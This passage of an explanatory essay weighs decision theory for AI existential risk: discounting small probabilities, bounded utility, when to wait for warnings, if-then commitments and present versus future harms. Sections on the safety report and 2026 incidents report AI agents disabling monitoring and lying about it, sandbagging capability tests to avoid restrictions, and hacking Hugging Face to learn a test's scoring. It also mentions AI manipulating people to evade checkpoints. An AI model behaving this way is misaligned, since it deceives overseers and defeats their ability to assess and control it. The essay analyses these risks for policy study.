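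Treating small probabilities as zero can also lead someone into a series of bad trades. Suppose she is certain to receive $1 million and again ignores probabilities of up to 5 percent. Someone offers her a guaranteed $50 if she accepts a 95 percent chance of the million instead. She ignores the lost 5 percentage points and agrees. She compares the next offer with her new position, so she accepts another $50 for a drop to 90 percent. After twenty such trades, she has exchanged a certain $1 million for $1,000.

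Tarsney proves a general version of this problem for any rule that always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the starting probability and however much is at stake. If every outcome could be at least slightly better, such a rule must either recommend a series of trades that leads back to where it started or fail to prefer a certain better outcome to a certain worse one. A lower threshold makes the series longer. Buffon's threshold requires 10,000 trades, and Monton's requires 2 quadrillion, which is more than anyone could make in a lifetime.

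Tarsney recommends a middle position that doesn't require people to be fanatics. Between a sure thing and a long shot, they may sometimes rationally choose either, as long as their choices are consistent with each other. The woman with the million could take the first nineteen trades, but she would have to refuse the twentieth because it would leave her with a sure $1,000 when she began with a sure $1 million. Tarsney admits that taking nineteen might still be unreasonable.

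### Limiting how much outcomes can count

Instead of ignoring small probabilities, one could limit the size of the prizes. A *bounded* utility function has a ceiling that no outcome can pass. Suppose, for instance, that saving $N$ lives has a utility of

$$u(N) = \frac{N}{N + 1{,}000{,}000},$$

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving 1,000 lives then has a utility of about 0.001. A 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of any number of lives can't be worth more than 10⁻¹⁸, so the charity easily beats the mythical substance. This rule has no threshold and avoids the St. Petersburg paradox, because every gamble has a finite expected utility.

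A bounded utility function also implies that saving the billionth person matters less than saving the first, which is hard to accept as a moral claim. Defenders can say that each life is equally valuable and that the function describes only an attitude to risk. The answer still depends on how high the ceiling is. If saving 1,000 lives had 99 percent of the greatest possible utility, it would be better to save them than to take a 90 percent chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. If the ceiling were high enough, the research would again be the better choice.

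For extinction, an upper limit on utility can even strengthen the case for acting on small probabilities. As Tarsney points out, someone who expects humanity to survive and flourish may think the world will probably end up close to the limit anyway. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0 and a flourishing future is within a trillionth of the maximum of 1. Saving one more life in that future adds less than a trillionth, while reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion adds about 100 trillionths to expected utility. As long as extinction is unlikely, bounded utility may therefore favour a tiny reduction in the risk over a life saved for certain.

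### Applying the thresholds to AI

We can compare these thresholds with the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe and with how much someone could reduce it. Buffon, Condorcet and Monton did not choose theirs with AI in mind, though, and the regulators' 1 in a million is for one person's risk of cancer or death. The table uses Kosonen's assumptions for donations and, for a career in AI safety, an optimistic risk reduction of one "microdoom", or 1 in a million.

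| | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Regulators (1 in a million) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk of 10%, the median in the AI Impacts survey | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Baseline risk of 1 in 20,000, within LeCun's "below 0.01%" | Zero | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reduction from $1 billion: 1 in 100,000 | Zero | Counts | Counts | Counts |
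| Reduction from one career: 1 in a million | Zero | Zero | Borderline | Counts |
| Reduction from $10,000: 1 in 10 billion | Zero | Zero | Zero | Counts |

Discounting the baseline risk doesn't help the sceptic much. Someone who agrees with LeCun could use Buffon's threshold to treat the risk as zero, but only if she is very confident in LeCun's estimate. Even a 5 percent chance that he is wrong about engineers making AI safe raises the risk to about 0.26 percent, which is 26 times the threshold.

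One person's risk reduction is much easier to dismiss, but whether it can be ignored depends on the version of discounting as well as the threshold. Suppose a donor accepts Buffon's threshold, puts the baseline risk at 10 percent, and can lower it by 1 in 10 billion by giving $10,000. Under tail discounting, she ignores only the worst 0.01 percent of outcomes. Most of the 10 percent remains, so her reduction still counts. Difference-making discounting gives it no weight, because her chance of making a difference is below the threshold. Tarsney objects to this second approach on the grounds that we should care how well things turn out, not how much of it is our own doing.

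For governments, Buffon's threshold is far too high if it applies to changes in probability. At $11.8 million a life, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about $39 billion to Americans alive today. A government using Buffon's threshold would count that benefit as zero and reject a programme that achieved it for $1 billion. Monton's threshold is so low that almost nobody could use it to justify ignoring the risk. On Kosonen's assumptions, any donation of more than five cents lowers the risk by enough to exceed it.

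A sceptic might prefer an intermediate threshold such as the regulators' 1 in a million, which would let a government act while excusing the individual donor. But a $1 billion fund could consist of 100,000 donations of $10,000 each, and anyone applying that threshold would then approve the fund as a whole while dismissing every contribution to it.

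## Should action wait until a potential danger becomes an actual one?

Someone can think an AI catastrophe is too probable to ignore and still want to wait before acting to prevent it. If the danger doesn't exist yet, people may learn more about it before it does, and they may find that they need no protection. LeCun reasoned similarly when he compared making superhuman AI safe to trying to make turbojets safe in 1930. But the evidence may arrive too late to act on.

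### What waiting costs

Suppose a danger has a probability $p$ of being real, once we have multiplied together all the doubts about whether it exists and whether it would do harm. If it is real and nobody stops it, it causes a loss $L$. People can remove it now at a cost $c$. Or they can wait for a warning, which has a probability $q$ of coming in time, and then remove the danger at a cost $C$. If early and late action both work fully, the expected cost of waiting is

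$$p\,\bigl(qC + (1-q)L\bigr).$$

Suppose a danger has a 5 percent chance of becoming actual. Preventing it would cost 2 now or 10 after a warning, and the catastrophe would cost 1,000. If the warning is 90 percent reliable, the expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 5.45, so acting now is better. If the warning is 99 percent reliable, the expected cost of waiting is about 1, so waiting is better. Late action accounts for only about 0.5 of the expected cost in both cases. The rest comes from the chance that the warning fails, so a small change in its reliability can reverse the decision.

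With the same costs, the reliability that would justify waiting depends on how probable the danger is:

| Chance that the danger is real | When waiting is better |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Always, even with no warning |
| 1% | If the warning is more than 81% reliable |
| 5% | If it is more than 97% reliable |
| 10% | If it is more than 99% reliable |
| 20% or more | Never |

Two people can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether to wait. LeCun is confident that developers would stop in time, which amounts to a high estimate of $q$. Bengio wants to start work on protection now, which makes sense if the warning might not come in time.

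The cost of acting now matters as much as how reliable the warning is. A measure that costs 0.5 instead of 2 is worth taking at once, even if a warning is certain to come. One that costs 20, perhaps because it delays the benefits of AI, should wait if the warning is more than 61 percent reliable. At 20, early action costs more than late action would, which can happen when people don't yet know what the danger is and have to guard against everything.

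The formula leaves out false alarms, which add to the cost of waiting. If the warning is 99 percent reliable but also has a 20 percent chance of sounding when there is no danger, people would often pay 10 unnecessarily, and the expected cost of waiting would rise from about 1 to 2.9.

It also assumes that early action works, which LeCun challenges with his comparison. An engineer in 1930 could have done little to make turbojets safe. If acting now removes only a tenth of the danger and people then wait for a warning that is 90 percent reliable, the total expected loss is 6.9, worse than the 5.45 for simply waiting. If acting now removes half the danger, the total is 4.7, and acting now is again better. So advocates of early action need to show that something useful can be done now, as well as that warnings are unreliable.

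### Finding out first

The *value of information* is how much learning something before deciding can be expected to improve the outcome. In the earlier case, acting now costs 2 and waiting costs 5.45. If a perfect test could show today whether the danger is real, people would act only in the 5 percent of cases where they needed to, at an average cost of 0.1. The test would be worth up to 1.9, the saving compared with acting now without it. If the test took so long that acting afterwards cost 10, it would be worth up to 1.5. If the result came after the catastrophe, the test would be worth nothing.

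Information is also worthless if it can't change the decision. Suppose there will be no later warning, and the test misses one real danger in five but never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability of danger from 5 percent to about 1 percent, but the expected loss is still about 10, so people should spend 2 on protection whatever the result. The larger the possible disaster, the more reliable a test must be before a clean result can justify going without protection.

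The value of keeping options open, which economists call *option value*, can favour acting early as well as waiting, though people often cite it as a reason to wait. Extinction can't be reversed, and nobody survives to learn from it. But a precaution can also be hard to reverse if it creates a law that governments never repeal or destroys an industry. In the example with a 99 percent reliable warning, waiting was better than acting now. But if people could recover three-quarters of the cost of acting now once they knew the danger wasn't real, the expected cost of early action would fall from 2 to about 0.6, and acting early would be better than waiting. It therefore takes much less evidence to justify a temporary measure than a permanent one.

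AI developers face a clear case of this when they decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can't recall the weights once they have released them. Since a developer who waits a month can still publish, option value favours caution here, though the delay also deprives people of a model they would have used.

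### The asteroid that might have hit

Astronomers recently had to decide how long to wait before acting on a danger whose probability they could measure. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across with a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. An asteroid of that size can devastate a region, but it wouldn't threaten humanity as a whole.

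Two international groups endorsed by the United Nations had already agreed on when to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which brings together observers and orbit specialists, issues a warning if an asteroid larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which would plan a mission to deflect an asteroid, becomes active if the chance is above 1 percent and the asteroid is larger than 50 metres. The figures below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and the statements on SMPAG's website.

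| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates impact threats from 0 to 10 |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG met and decided it was too early for immediate action |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG discussed possible activities but thought it premature to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability reached its peak |
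| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations halved it |
| 20 February | 0.28% | Further observations lowered it again |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear |

IAWN sent its first warning on 29 January. In early February, according to its *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), it decided to issue another notice if the probability passed 10 percent, the agreed threshold for starting preparations on the ground, or fell below 1 percent. It would also report if the probability was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view around April.

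ESA, the European Space Agency, explained that a rise like the one from 1.2 to 3.1 percent was to be expected while astronomers narrowed down the asteroid's path, though newspaper readers may have thought things were getting worse. For example, the asteroid's possible positions on the day might form a line 100 Earths long, with the Earth somewhere on it, so that the chance of impact is 1 percent. New observations then rule out half of the line. If the Earth is in the remaining half, the chance doubles to 2 percent, and if it isn't, the chance falls to zero. These results are equally likely, so the average is still 1 percent. The first estimate already allowed for both, so the later rise didn't show that it had been too low.

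Waiting worked well here because information arrived quickly and astronomers worked hard to get it. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the asteroid faded until only the largest telescopes could measure its position. A full moon then stopped observations for about a week. The observations that removed the threat came in the second half of February. Astronomers last saw the asteroid from the ground on 23 March, and nobody expected to see it again until 2028.

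If the risk had still been 3 percent in April, waiting would have looked much worse. A mission takes years to build, and according to *2024 YR4* (2026), which searches old telescope images for earlier sightings, 2028 is too late to prepare one. SMPAG had planned to meet again by early May, around the time the asteroid would disappear from view. SMPAG might then have had to start work on a mission that would probably prove unnecessary.

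When the asteroid faded from view, it still had about a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon, which could have endangered satellites around the Earth. Astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might still see it, two years before anyone could look again from the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and rules out any impact with the Earth over the next 100 years.

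AI lacks most of what made this possible. The astronomers had a tested theory, which Narayanan and Kapoor find missing for AI. They also knew the exact day of the possible impact, and nothing they did could make the asteroid more dangerous. AI developers have no such date, and they are building the thing they are trying to assess. The example still shows that people can take a 1 percent risk seriously without treating it as an emergency, since the astronomers used telescope time at 1 percent and left the spacecraft for later.

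### Striking first

The most disputed cases of acting against a potential threat come from war. *Preemption* is an attack on an enemy who is about to attack, such as bombing enemy aircraft as they prepare to take off. *Prevention* is an attack on an enemy who might become able or willing to attack later, such as bombing a reactor because it might one day produce material for a bomb. International lawyers disagree about preemption but are generally much more hostile to preventive war.

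Preemption resembles ordinary self-defence. Finkelstein (1999) observes in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that we may kill someone we "reasonably fear is about to kill" us. (She uses "preemptive" differently, for threats meant to deter.) Reasonable fear isn't certainty, so this rule lets people act on a threat that may turn out not to exist. Someone who kills an attacker whose gun was a toy has made a terrible mistake but may have done nothing wrong.

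Under the model of waiting, imminence seems to matter because it limits what can be gained by waiting. If the enemy's planes are on the runway, the danger is very probably real, and further warning is unlikely to come in time. If the attack is years away, spies and inspectors can learn more, and diplomacy may remove the danger with much less harm than war. The American government justified the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 largely by Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. United Nations inspectors were still searching the country before the invasion. Investigators found no stockpiles afterwards, so letting the inspectors finish might have been very valuable.

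But imminence is only a rough guide, because the last chance to prevent a harm can come long before the harm. The last chance for a mission against the asteroid 2024 YR4 would have come years before its possible impact in December 2032. A danger decades away can need attention now if it will be impossible to stop later. Action on a danger due next week can wait until Friday if a phone call then would still stop it.

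The journalist Ron Suskind used the name *one percent doctrine* for a rule he attributed to Dick Cheney, vice-president under George W. Bush. In November 2001, Cheney was considering whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. He said that if there was a 1 percent chance that they were, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

The doctrine's mistake is to treat a 1 percent chance as a certainty. Suppose a military strike would kill 5,000 people and prevent an attack that would kill 100,000. If the attack is certain, the strike saves 95,000 lives on balance. If the attack has a 1 percent chance of happening, the strike kills 5,000 people to save 1,000 in expectation. A government that applied the doctrine to a hundred such suspicions would kill 500,000 people to prevent, on average, one attack. The attack's probability would have to exceed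 5 percent for the strike to save more lives than it takes, on average. This calculation leaves aside whether it is right to kill people who may have planned nothing.

Acting on a 1 percent chance can still be right. If the attack would kill 10 million people, a 1 percent chance of it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, which may justify a measure that would do far less harm. We can make this argument without pretending that the attack is certain. As with Price's warnings, a 1 percent chance of nuclear terrorism can justify an urgent investigation even if it can't justify a war.

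In the Noema essay, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers challenge people who worry about extinction. If we really think superintelligent AI is a plausible existential risk, they ask, why not stop all AI research, or "preemptively bomb data centers"? (In the terms used here, the bombing would be preventive.) They suspect most AI researchers would refuse, and infer that these researchers consider extinction a remote possibility. But researchers could refuse even if they thought the risk was large. Byrnes, for example, thought it was very large and still leaned against a ban on training the largest models. Bombing would also kill people, might start a war and would probably only move the research elsewhere. Only someone who thought that a real risk justified any response would be following the one percent doctrine.

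### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards and his co-authors have a more constructive argument for waiting. When one species wipes out another, they write in Noema, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. They argue that AI can't yet do any of these to us, and that people would see it coming:

- **Resources.** AI systems depend on people to mine metals, make chips and keep power stations running. A superintelligent AI might find us superfluous only if all of this were automated, which would take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software.
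- **Weapons.** An AI could kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Governments would first have to build weapons that work in this way, and we should then be "ringing alarm bells".
- **Environment.** AI's use of energy could grow enough to do serious damage, but people decide whether to build the data centres.

They call these stages checkpoints. They argue that each would be visible, so we will know in advance when the danger is becoming credible. They don't want research on existential risk to stop in the meantime, but they object to making it a global priority.

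This is an argument for a high $q$, and some of it is persuasive. An AI that killed everyone before it could run the power stations would soon lose power, so a capable system with long-term goals would have reason to keep us alive until then. The checkpoints are also specific enough to watch for, unlike a vague promise to act when the evidence is good enough.

A visible checkpoint is useful only if people stop at it, though. Companies will automate the economy one step at a time, starting with a warehouse, then a mine, then a chip factory. Each step will have good commercial reasons behind it, and none will look like the one to refuse. Data centres may already illustrate the problem. Noema counts any expansion of AI's infrastructure as a checkpoint, and Bengio and colleagues report that companies have since announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in that infrastructure. People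 have objected to the electricity bills, but few have treated the construction as a reason to reconsider the risk of extinction.

By the time a checkpoint is obvious, acting on it may also be very expensive. A society that depends on automated farms and factories can't easily turn them off, so $C$ grows while people wait. Some disasters could also happen without passing the checkpoints. A person who used AI to design a pathogen wouldn't need an automated economy, and a system that took power without killing anyone could leave the miners and electricians at work.

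The essay considers how an AI might get round the checkpoints by manipulating people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. It proposes working on manipulation that already happens, such as scams, because predicting a superintelligence's tactics doesn't yield concrete safeguards. That may well be the best place to start, but it is a reason to act now, and it doesn't assure us that the warning will come in time.

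### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The report doesn't recommend any particular policy.

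Its chapter on *loss of control* covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The chapter draws on work published before December 2025 and concludes that the systems of that time lacked the abilities to pose such a risk. They lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers. But in laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Nobody yet knows whether such behaviour will become dangerous as the systems improve.

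To cause harm, an AI system with a dangerous ability must also tend to use it against people's intentions and operate somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A chatbot that answers questions about train times has fewer opportunities than an agent that can move money or rent computers. Bengio and colleagues therefore count decisions about access and permissions among those that affect future risk. Governments and companies can restrict access and permissions before anyone knows how dangerous a system is, and relax the restrictions later. That makes these restrictions good candidates for early action under the model, although they also make the systems less useful.

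The usual way to look for a warning is to test models before releasing them. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Tracking an asteroid doesn't have this problem, because being watched doesn't change its path. If models can hide what they can do, a clean result may not justify doing nothing, as with the test that missed a fifth of real dangers.

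### Commitments that wait for a trigger

One response to the dilemma is to decide now what to do later. In an *if-then commitment*, a company promises that if a model reaches a stated level of some dangerous ability, then it will add particular safeguards or withhold the model. People who doubt that the ability will ever arrive can agree to this, because they give up little if they are right. It also means nobody has to design a response during a crisis.

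In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents containing plans of this kind. The documents differ in which risks they cover, how they define the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers also released new models with extra safeguards that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. These developers took practical measures against a possible danger without waiting for proof that the models were dangerous.

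These commitments had mixed results in 2026. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor after internal safety tests.

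So the thresholds did lead companies to do things that cost them money. But Anthropic's change shows that a company can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A pause costs most when rivals are close behind, which is also when a company is likely to be moving fastest. Bengio and colleagues add that before a model is released, outsiders have no established way to check the developer's decision that its risk is acceptable. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, three separate centres calculated the probability of impact, and none of them had a commercial interest in the result.

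Choosing the threshold is also harder than it was for asteroids. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is still difficult to say when a model is likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be mandatory. A threshold that is too low produces false alarms, which people may learn to ignore, while one that is too high may bring the warning too late. Setting several thresholds would help, with modest steps such as closer monitoring at the lowest and a pause only at the highest, much as IAWN sends a notice at 1 percent and starts planning on the ground at 10 percent.

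### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. For one kind of harm, unauthorised hacking by AI agents, the potential threat has become an actual one.

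Extinction would require much more than happened in these incidents. The agents were already trying to break into systems because they were taking part in tests of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. That falls far short of a lasting plan to gain power over people. The incidents also didn't show that the agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down. The fourth claim in Carlsmith's chain is that deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. The incidents are closer to this than anything he could point to in 2021, but they did far less damage.

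How much these incidents should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they would be if AI were easy to control. Suppose incidents like these had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if advanced AI will be dangerous, and a 45 percent chance if it won't, since careless testing can cause them in either case. Someone who first put the probability of danger at 5 percent should raise it to about 9.5 percent. Someone who thinks the incidents were nearly as likely if AI is safe should hardly change her estimate.

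People who want to wait can point out that in these incidents trouble appeared while the damage was still limited, and that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. But it was the victim, Hugging Face, that noticed the attack and disclosed it, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and those agents were apparently making little effort to stay hidden for long.

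## Should harms that are already happening come first?

Even someone who wants to act early against existential risk has to decide what to give up for it. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and wanted people to discuss and contain "actual risks" instead. Price later criticised their editorial at length. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had written a month before it appeared that the present risks were "real and here now". Mitchell made a similar complaint in the Munk Debate.

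### The case for present harms

If a bank uses a biased program to decide who gets a loan, the program harms the people it wrongly rejects. This is clear without any forecast about superhuman machines. But expected value calculations already account for that certainty by weighting each harm by its probability, so the case for putting present harms first needs other reasons too.

One reason is that the victims are identifiable. The rejected applicants can describe what happened to them, and the bank can compensate them. They may also be poorer than the people who profit from the program, which would make the harm unfair. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar point about poorer countries, with the complaint that the wealthy can worry about existential risk while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering". People who have been wronged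 have a claim to redress that people merely at risk don't have. It is less clear that they have a stronger claim to protection, because an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, probably including most of the loan applicants.

A better reason to put present harms first is that people can check whether a remedy works. The bank can change its program and compare this year's loans with last year's. Suppose a fund spends $1 million a year on each of ten projects, only one of which works. Over ten years, the working project gets $10 million of the fund's $100 million. If the fund can identify that project after a year and move all its money there, the project gets $91 million. Researchers on existential risk can check intermediate results, such as whether a technique stops a model from lying in a test, but they can't check whether they have prevented extinction.

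The last reason is that money and attention are limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) relies on this in a milder version of the argument. The article accepts that it would be extremely risky to build superintelligent AI before solving the problem of *misalignment*, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. But it considers such systems remote, and recommends that policymakers and researchers with shrinking resources spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. (Meta, which develops AI, is a donor to Brookings. A note under the article denies that donations influenced it.)

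### The distraction argument

*Nature*'s editors also claimed that talk of doomsday makes present harms harder to deal with. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' reasons. Such talk supposedly encourages countries to race each other, attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation, and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion.

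Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction causes these things. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry about extinction. Technology executives were already powerful, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries used similar power to play down risks. A company that exaggerated the dangers of its own products would also invite regulation. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The paper therefore isn't neutral, but its objections about cause and effect seem sound.

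Byrnes rejected the distraction argument because it would apply to every problem. By that logic, climate change would be a distraction from obesity, and obesity from the attack on the US Capitol. He wrote that when someone tells him they work on nuclear disarmament, he thanks them rather than telling them to work on AI. He also objected that the argument assumes extinction is improbable. If AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as he believes, the danger deserves attention even if other serious problems get less.

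A commenter replied that we can't avoid ranking problems. If a government spent billions on rescuing one man from Mars and neglected much cheaper ways of saving lives, it couldn't defend that choice by saying that the world has more than one problem. Politicians can also use a minor controversy to keep voters from noticing something worse.

Byrnes agreed that trade-offs exist, but he doubted that people who call extinction a distraction have compared it with more immediate harms. He imagined that out-of-control AI has a 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people in the next 20 years, while simpler AI is certain to worsen inequality and weaken democratic norms within a year. The risk from out-of-control AI amounts to 800 million expected deaths, even though the harm from simpler AI may feel more alarming.

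Byrnes has a good answer to anyone who thinks we shouldn't discuss extinction while other problems exist. But he hasn't shown that extinction gets the right share of attention, and the commenter is right to ask whether it does. It also matters whether the two concerns compete at all, since someone alarmed by a story about extinction might go on to read about biased software.

### What the experiments found

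*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how it was written. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much impact they would have. The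 headlines about existential risk changed the ratings by these amounts:

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

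Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably pass the usual 5 percent standard by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for this. After the correction, there was still clear evidence that the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harms. The headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms in Study 1, but the evidence for this was weak in Study 3.

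The drop of 0.42 points is the only result in the table that supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and it didn't reappear in Study 3. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points in Study 3, which is consistent with a small drop but probably not with one of 0.42. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

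Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present problems. The word "automatically" is appropriately cautious, because a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament with one free week or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The experiments didn't measure what either would do.

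A later study suggests that talk of extinction may have a different drawback. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They also report that hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until news stories in August 2025 connected AI with suicide. The researchers work for organisations that want to influence public opinion or policy, and they didn't test whether one message distracts from another. But if they are right, campaigners who talk only about extinction may be missing a chance to win support for regulation, including rules that would make extinction less likely.

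### Budgets and laws

Most of the available evidence about funding comes from 2023, the year of the best-known warnings about extinction. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, about a quarter as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The warnings didn't stop this funding, though nobody knows what the donors would have given without them.

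The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence of competition. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers reasonably thought that an international meeting should concentrate on global dangers and that existing processes were better suited to bias and misinformation.

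Swoboda and colleagues point out that legislators still address present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This counts against the claim that politicians have abandoned present harms for future ones. It doesn't show that the two never compete, because politicians would have acted the same way if they had been forced to choose and had chosen present harms.

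### The cost of each mistake

Price thinks *Nature*'s editors overlooked that wrongly dismissing a danger of extinction would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously. A criminal court puts the burden of proof on the prosecution because it considers convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to set the danger aside should have the heavier burden of proof. Price doubts that the editors had the expertise to be certain enough, and calls their dismissal "little short of reckless". He also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since decisions about AI today may limit what anyone can do later.

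This is a strong reply to people who want the discussion to stop. It is less helpful for dividing a budget, because a large programme may use money that would have helped someone else, so a false alarm can also harm people. Price accepts that limited time and money force us to choose. He recommends that researchers consider short-term and long-term risks together, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation, but he doesn't say how much money each should get.

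### Dividing a budget

Suppose a government has $60 million to divide between a present harm that is almost certain to kill 1,000 people and a catastrophe that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion. The first $10 million spent on the present harm saves 200 lives. The first $10 million spent on the catastrophe removes one part in 5,000 of the risk, which saves 160 lives in expectation. Each further $10 million does half as much good as the last, because the most effective work comes first. (All of these numbers are invented.)

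| Spending on each problem | Lives saved from the present harm | Expected lives saved from the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 200 | 160 |
| Second $10 million | 100 | 80 |
| Third $10 million | 50 | 40 |
| Fourth $10 million | 25 | 20 |

The best plan is to put each $10 million wherever it saves the most lives. Each problem then gets $30 million, and the government saves 630 lives in expectation. Spending all $60 million on the present harm would save about 394, and spending it all on the catastrophe would save 315.

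In this example, the present harm comes first because it gets the first $10 million, but the next $10 million should go to preventing the catastrophe. A stricter rule would fund no prevention until the government had dealt with every present harm. No government has ever eliminated fraud or discrimination, so that rule would postpone prevention indefinitely.

How the money should be divided depends on the probability of the catastrophe, if we assume that the same work always removes the same fraction of the risk:

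| Chance of the catastrophe | Best use of the $60 million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | At least $40 million for the catastrophe and at least $10 million for the present harm |
| 1 in 10,000 | $30 million for each |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million for the catastrophe and $50 million for the present harm |
| 1 in a million | Everything for the present harm |

At a probability of 1 in 100,000, preventing the catastrophe is a low priority but still gets some money. Even at 1 in a million, it would get a share if the budget rose to $80 million, because the best opportunities to reduce the present harm would already be funded.

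An individual donor doesn't have the same reason to split her money. If she has $1,000, her gift is too small to use up the best opportunities on either side, so she does the most good by giving all of it to the problem where the next dollar helps more. Which problem that is depends on what others are already spending. If other donors have put $30 million into reducing the present harm and nothing into preventing the catastrophe, her money would do more against the catastrophe, even though the first dollar would have done more against the present harm.

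### Shared measures and conflicts

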